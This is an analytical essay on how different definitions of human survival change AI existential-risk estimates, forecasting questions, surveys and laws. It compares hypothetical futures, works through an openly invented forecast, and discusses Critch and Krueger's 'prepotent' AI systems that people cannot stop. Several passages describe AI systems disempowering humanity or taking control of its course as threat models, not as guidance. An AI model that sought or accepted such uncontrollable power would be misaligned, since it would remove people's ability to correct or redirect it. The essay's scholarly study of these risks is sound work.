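Being free to leave a system, being able to manage outside it, and having the power to veto, revise or replace what it does are three different things. A miner in a remote town can resign whenever he likes, but he probably won't if the company owns every house and shop for 200 miles. A prisoner who grew up on a farm may be able to feed himself outside but isn't free to go. An emigrant may escape a government that she could never have changed.

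Few people in a modern city could live without its water and electricity, so dependence alone can't make a system bad. Dependence matters because it weakens people's position if the system starts to treat them badly. Even if they can't all farm, being able to join another system may protect them enough.

Many systems depend on their members but can keep working when those members are harmed. A tobacco company depends entirely on its customers, and smoking kills up to half of those who don't quit. A mountain guide roped to her clients has a much stronger reason to look after them, because if they fall, she may fall too. This kind of tie can make up for a lack of independence. A small child can't leave her family or live without it, but she is usually safe because her parents can't be happy while she is miserable.

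Leaving is hard to define once minds have merged. Sotala and Valpola list as open questions whether two merged minds could separate again, and whether there is a stage after which separation would do serious damage. If Albert and Bob have merged into Albob, and Albob says he wants to stay merged, we can't ask Albert separately whether he agrees.

### Two versions of the composite

Rainey's copied firms are a good way to picture the composite, in which collectives of people and machines compete and multiply without anyone directing them. For example, a collective that runs a port could copy its AI system to another coast, take on ten thousand people there, and run a second port the same way.

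If survival requires only that the human-machine system persist, humanity survives. It also survives on the species view, because *Homo sapiens* still has members, but not on the control view, because nobody can change the course. None of these conclusions depends on how the people live, which the description does not specify.

In one version, people can move between collectives or live in towns and on farms outside them. A collective that treats its members badly loses them to its rivals and makes fewer copies of itself. Competition then benefits people, as it does when employers short of staff have to raise wages. All three conditions hold, at least while the collectives need people.

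In another version, the collectives own all the land. Each raises its children to fit its routines, so no other collective would want them. A collective that allows its members less sleep and less say in decisions can use the resources this saves to copy itself more often. After enough rounds of copying, most people live in collectives like that, although nobody planned it. There may be more people than in the first version, and the system may be larger and more stable, but none of the conditions holds.

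Someone who defines human survival as the survival of the system has to say that humanity survives equally well in both versions. If they added the three conditions to their definition, humanity would survive only in the first. But those conditions are about what people can do and how their lives go, so the definition would then be about protecting people, and the system would matter for what it does for them.

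The system view also needs a minimum number of people. A collective of ten thousand people might automate one job after another until it had only ten members, and then none. It would stop being a human-machine system only when the last person was gone. As long as the ten remaining caretakers still had something to contribute, the system would be as complete as ever, and by a definition that considered only the whole, nothing would yet have happened to humanity.

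## How the definition changes risk estimates, surveys and laws

A collective with ten human caretakers left would count as survival on the species and system views, but on the control view humanity might have ended long before. The definitions disagree in the same way about the six test futures in the table. There, "yes" means humanity survives, and a condition follows where a future's description leaves something open.

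| What has to survive | Dependent population | Implanted population | Uploaded population | Composite | Reserve | Heirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biological species | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Persons | Yes | Yes, if a person is a mind and replacement is slow enough | Only if scanning preserves the person | Yes | Yes | No, unless a machine can be one of us |
| Abilities, culture and institutions | Only if people still take part in them | Yes, unless bodies are essential | Yes, unless bodies are essential | Depends on what members can do | Only if residents keep a culture going | Yes, if machines can take part |
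| Successors of any kind | Yes | Yes | Yes, if uploads are conscious | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human control | No | Yes | Yes, if uploads count as human | No | No, unless running their own affairs is enough | No, unless the heirs count as human |
| The human-machine system | No, if the machines need nothing from people | Yes | Yes, if uploads count as people | Yes | No | No |

No two rows have the same set of verdicts. The species view and the control view lead to opposite verdicts on both the dependent and the implanted populations.

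### One forecast, many risks

Suppose that a forecaster gives the following chances for the state of the world in the year 2300. All the numbers are invented.

- Human life under human direction: 45%
- The dependent population: 15%
- The implanted population: 8%
- The uploaded population: 4%
- The composite: 10%
- The reserve: 3%
- The heirs: 5%
- Extinction with no successor: 10%

To find the risk to humanity, she adds up the futures in which humanity has not survived.

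| What has to survive | Futures that count as losses | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any conscious successor | extinction 10 | 10% |
| Persons, if uploading preserves them | heirs 5 + extinction 10 | 15% |
| Persons, if uploading does not preserve them | uploaded 4 + heirs 5 + extinction 10 | 19% |
| The biological species | implanted 8 + uploaded 4 + heirs 5 + extinction 10 | 27% |
| Human control, if the heirs count as human | dependent 15 + composite 10 + reserve 3 + extinction 10 | 38% |
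| Human control, if they do not | dependent 15 + composite 10 + reserve 3 + heirs 5 + extinction 10 | 43% |
| Both the species and human control | dependent 15 + implanted 8 + uploaded 4 + composite 10 + reserve 3 + heirs 5 + extinction 10 | 55% |

Some of these figures depend on further assumptions. The 10% figure applies if uploads are conscious, and it rises to 14% if they aren't. An animalist, who thinks each of us is an organism, would add the implanted population to the 19% and get 27%, the same as on the species view. Uploads count as human in the control figures, which would be 4 points higher if they didn't.

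The risk of losing the human-machine system is 18% if we count the reserve, the heirs and extinction as losses. It rises to 33% if we also count the dependent population, on the view that its machines have left the system because they need nothing from people. The risk to culture is the hardest to estimate. It could be as low as 10% if every group that inherits some human culture keeps it alive, or as high as 55% if culture needs human bodies and people who still take part in the most important work.

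The forecaster's beliefs about what will happen are the same in every row, yet her highest figure is five and a half times her lowest. The size of this gap depends on the probability she gives the mixed futures, which totals 45% here. If she gave each a tenth of that probability and moved the rest to life under human direction, her figures would range only from 10% to 14.5%.

The choice of definition can also reverse a decision. Suppose governments are considering a machine guardian that would run every army, power grid and biology laboratory. It would cut the chance of extinction with no successor from 10% to 5%, but raise the chance of a dependent population from 15% to 25% and lower the chance of life under human direction from 45% to 40%. The risk to the species would fall from 27% to 22%, while the risk to human control would rise from 43% to 48%. People who agree on what the guardian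 would do could therefore disagree about whether it makes humanity safer, depending on which definition they use.

Cremer and Kemp warn that moral assumptions hidden in a definition can affect which risks researchers prioritize and which policies they recommend. In this example, anyone can easily find the assumptions by redoing the sums, but that would be much harder if the forecaster had published only "27%".

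### Why we can't just multiply

The last row of the table counts a future as a loss if either the species or human control is gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines existential catastrophe in a similar way. The paper is an October preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It contains no risk estimates of its own and is useful mainly for explaining how such estimates fit together.

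They distinguish three endpoints: biological extinction, the permanent loss of enough civilizational capacity for a viable human future, and the permanent loss of meaningful human agency. An existential catastrophe is the union of the three, which means that at least one of them happens:

E = E(bio) ∪ E(civ) ∪ E(agency)

The endpoints can overlap, so adding their probabilities can count some futures twice. In the invented example, the species is lost in 27% of cases and human control in 43%, which add up to 70%. But both are lost in the heirs and extinction futures, which make up 15% of cases. Subtracting this overlap shows that at least one is lost in 55% of cases.

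Multiplying the chances of survival doesn't work either, because it assumes that losing the species makes losing control no more or less likely. If everyone dies, both are lost. The species has a 73% chance of surviving and human control has a 57% chance, so multiplying would give about a 42% chance that both survive and put the risk at 58%. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore don't assume that the endpoints are independent. They add that we can't directly combine estimates with different time limits or starting points, such as the chance of extinction by 2100 following a nuclear war and the chance of disempowerment by 2300.

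Sienicki and Sienicki's endpoint of lost capacity covers a future missing from the example. After an irreversible collapse into farming and fishing villages, the species would survive and the villagers might still run their own affairs. This would count as a loss under the lost-capacity endpoint, but not necessarily under the definitions in the species and control rows.

They also show how an analyst who looks only for disasters can underestimate the risk. The probability of an existential outcome has two parts:

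P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilization-scale catastrophe. Suppose that extinction and the reserve, which make up 13% of the example, both follow such a catastrophe, and that in another 7% of cases people recover from one and stay in charge. A catastrophe then has a 20% chance of happening and a 65% chance of ending badly if it does, which multiply to 13%. The other 42 points of the 55% come from futures reached without a catastrophe, such as the dependent population.

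Sienicki and Sienicki treat biological extinction, their first endpoint, as existential because they assume it would also destroy humanity's future prospects. They say that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would need to define continuity and revise the classification. In the example, accepting the implanted population, the uploads and the heirs as successors would reduce the risk from 55% to 38%.

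### What AI researchers have estimated

AI Impacts, a research project, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. In its 2016 survey, respondents considered a time when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) reports that the median researcher gave 5% to "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)".

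The "e.g." means that other outcomes about as bad also count, and respondents had to decide which ones. The wording also presupposes that extinction is extremely bad. A researcher who would be proud of the heirs might have rated the heirs' world "extremely good".

The question in later editions was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace and colleagues reported the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause such an outcome was 5%, with or without a limit of the next hundred years. The median was 10% for the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it.

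Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than AI causing them by any means. The longer question probably brought a particular danger to mind. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

With disempowerment added, the question covers more of what people worry about, but it leaves most of the test futures unclassified. The reserve presumably counts. The dependent population has been permanently disempowered, but a respondent might not think this is as severe as extinction when everyone lives well, and the same is true of the composite. Whether the implanted population, the uploads and the heirs count depends on what each respondent means by "the human species". A researcher who shared the invented forecast and attributed every loss in it to AI could answer 13% by counting only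 extinction and the reserve, or 55% by counting everything. We can't tell from the published median which reading respondents had in mind.

### Five thousand people or a million

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided some of this vagueness in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, "extinction" meant a population below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

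According to the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

A practical advantage of the tournament's 5,000-person threshold is that humanity would count as extinct if only the last old woman were alive, as most people would expect. The reserve's ten thousand residents would be enough for humanity to count as surviving. But if their number slowly fell to 4,999, humanity would count as extinct, even though life in the village might be otherwise unchanged.

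The tournament also asked in which year humans would go extinct and how many would be born from 2023 onwards. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, explains that for these questions a human was a biological creature that met at least one of three conditions:

- It descends from humans of 2022 through a chain of live births.
- It could mate with humans of 2022 and produce viable offspring.
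- At least half of 100 randomly selected biology professors from 2022 would identify it as *Homo*.

These conditions cover more than the living species. Torres's wise and altruistic *Gedanken experimentus* would count as human because a chain of births links them to us, and so would our descendants if they turned into placid grazing animals. A Neanderthal brought back by cloning would also count, since the professors need only recognize the genus *Homo*. The uploads and the heirs wouldn't count, because they aren't biological. Neither would the implanted population once they had replaced all their tissue, though the conditions don't specify when someone who is part tissue and part device stops being a biological creature.

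The median superforecaster predicted extinction in the year 15,000, and the median expert in 6261. A separate survey of college graduates, mainly in the United States and Britain, produced a median of 2500. Williams describes the graduates as more pessimistic, which is the natural interpretation, but under this definition, someone who expects everyone to upload happily in 2500 should also give that date. She reports that tournament participants disagreed about whether technology would produce post-human beings. The graduates gave no reasons for their answers, so nobody knows how many of them, if any, had a good outcome in mind.

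Their answers may not have been careful forecasts. The median graduate expected only 9 billion future births, but at the current rate of about 130 million a year, there would be 62 billion by 2500. One reader of Williams's post suggested that people had simply pictured an extinction scenario and written down when it might happen.

In 2023, the institute ran a follow-up with 11 people who doubted that AI posed much existential risk and 11 who were worried about it. Jhrosenberg, a project member, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the follow-up's main question defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse was unrecoverable if, for at least a million years beginning before 2100, the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million.

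By this standard, the reserve is an existential catastrophe if it starts early enough and lasts long enough. Under the definition used in the tournament a year earlier, the same ten thousand people would have counted as humanity's survival. Both definitions count the dependent population as a success because it has many members and an enormous economy.

The median skeptic put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the median worried participant put it at about 20%. The follow-up also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists extinction, declines in population and very low self-reported well-being among them. For this wider set, the medians were much closer, at about 30% for skeptics and 40% for worried participants. Both the definition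 and the time limit had changed, so it is hard to say how much each narrowed the gap. Still, two groups that seem to disagree hugely about "AI risk" may disagree much less about whether AI will eventually do something terrible.

Better forecasting won't settle what should count as survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. These questions cover topics such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks, so someone could have predicted all 38 correctly without having a view on whether an upload is human.

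### Collecting a bet on your own extinction

Forecasting websites need precise definitions because somebody has to declare each question settled. Metaculus, where volunteers post and answer such questions, has used a definition that later inspired the tournament's. It requires a human to be a biological creature who descends from people of about the year 2000 through live births, or who could have viable offspring with them. It explicitly excludes AIs, emulated minds, and genetically engineered beings of another species who grew in artificial wombs. Under this definition, humanity isn't extinct as long as one human is alive anywhere.

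The test futures are fairly easy to classify under this definition, though some results are strange. The uploaded population is extinct, so an upload who had bet on extinction would win the bet. If parents used artificial wombs for a few generations, the chain of live births would break, and their descendants would count as human only if they could still have children with people of 2000. People who have replaced only part of their bodies are again borderline cases.

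jzima's Metaculus question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), stood at 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters. On a later question, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024), 76 forecasters put the chance at 2%. Some of this difference may come from the threshold, since a few thousand survivors would separate the two outcomes, but the second group is small and may simply contain more people who worry about AI. Other Metaculus forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million this century, so they expected most falls of that size to leave survivors for at least that long.

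A market on another forecasting site, Manifold, uses a very different definition. *If humanity survives to 2100* is about how high people in 2023 should have put the risk from AI, and it counts non-biological successors as humanity if biological humans "voluntarily turned into" them. Under this definition, the implanted population survives, and so do the uploads if everyone was scanned willingly. The heirs don't count as humanity, because nobody turned into them.

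Voluntariness is sensible to care about, but it is an odd condition for survival. If employers hired only uploads and people had themselves scanned to avoid poverty, the market's author would have to decide whether they had volunteered in order to decide whether humanity had survived. The market's rules also don't cover a case in which half the population volunteered and the police forced the rest to be scanned. The author plans to resolve the market in 2100 by polling philosophers, AI professionals and superintelligences, among others, so some of the voters may be successors themselves.

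### An American law

In 2022 the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence legislation. The act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as a risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization worldwide. The Secretary of Homeland Security has to report to Congress on both every ten years.

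The Act lists severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. Officials can use the ordinary meaning of "human extinction" for all of these except emerging technologies, which could produce all six test futures. Congress didn't define "human", so the Act doesn't settle whether the implanted population, the uploads or the heirs count as human.

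The reserve would surely count as a global catastrophe, if only because billions of people would be missing. The dependent population and the composite are less clear, since their civilizations might be richer and more stable than ours. One official could argue that losing control of a civilization harms it, while another could reply that nothing has been set back.

The Act also requires plans for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe, including food, water, shelter, communications, health services and public safety. The dependent population has all of these. The Act fits poorly with a future in which everything works but nobody can change it, because it was written for emergencies in which things stop working.

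### Why Critch and Krueger chose extinction

Critch and Krueger wrote their 2020 report to help AI researchers think about which technical work might make human extinction less likely. They chose extinction over a broader class of disasters because it is relatively concrete and most people agree that preventing it is important. Computer scientists could then discuss their own subject without first agreeing on what would make a future good.

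They acknowledge that even "human" could become ambiguous. They don't say whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of human minds kept running. They suspect the answer makes little difference to most current approaches to safety, though it might become important later.

This is reasonable for many of the research directions they discuss, such as making an AI system easier to understand or shut down, but less convincing for one of their main arguments. Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. They argue that such a system would probably kill us unless people took great care, because humans need particular temperatures, air, water and food, and most possible states of the Earth don't provide them. Machines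 can already work under the ocean and on Mars, and uploads might be able to as well, so the argument gives much less reason to fear for humanity if uploads count as human.

Critch and Krueger also distinguish losing control from dying out. They call a prepotent system "misaligned" only if the human species could not survive it. The machines that look after the dependent population would be prepotent, since no human decision can change the course, but they would not be misaligned in this sense. Critch and Krueger say a different threshold might make sense in discussions less focused on survival.

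They also distinguish extinction that people can't prevent from extinction that people could prevent at every point but don't. Their report is mainly about the first kind. The Earth would remain survivable throughout if the humans who preceded the heirs went extinct by choosing smaller and smaller families, but not if the heirs poisoned everyone.

### What the public minds losing

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how ordinary people think about extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). About 2,500 people took part, drawn from the American public, the British public and British students. In the main experiments, participants compared three outcomes adapted from Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone.

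Nearly everybody can agree that a catastrophe killing 80% of people is worse than no catastrophe, and that extinction is worse still, so it is more revealing to ask which of these two differences is larger. With today's population, the catastrophe would kill more than six billion people. Extinction would kill fewer than two billion more, but it would also prevent every future generation from existing. Parfit thought the second difference was much larger. In the experiment's basic version, only about 23% of participants agreed.

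The share rose to 44% when the victims were zebras and to 47% when the catastrophe sterilized people without killing them. It also rose when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. It reached 77% when they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future that was better than today in every way.

The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. The results also suggest that people have no single fixed idea of what they want to save. In the basic version, most participants judged as though individual persons mattered most. More participants considered the species when the question was about zebras, and most cared about humanity's potential once they had a clear picture of it. People surveyed about how bad human extinction would be could therefore give quite different answers depending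 on what they were told first.

In each of these comparisons, nobody replaced humanity after extinction. People told that conscious machines would carry on after the last human died might have found the second gap smaller, because something valuable would continue, or larger, particularly if the machines had caused the deaths.
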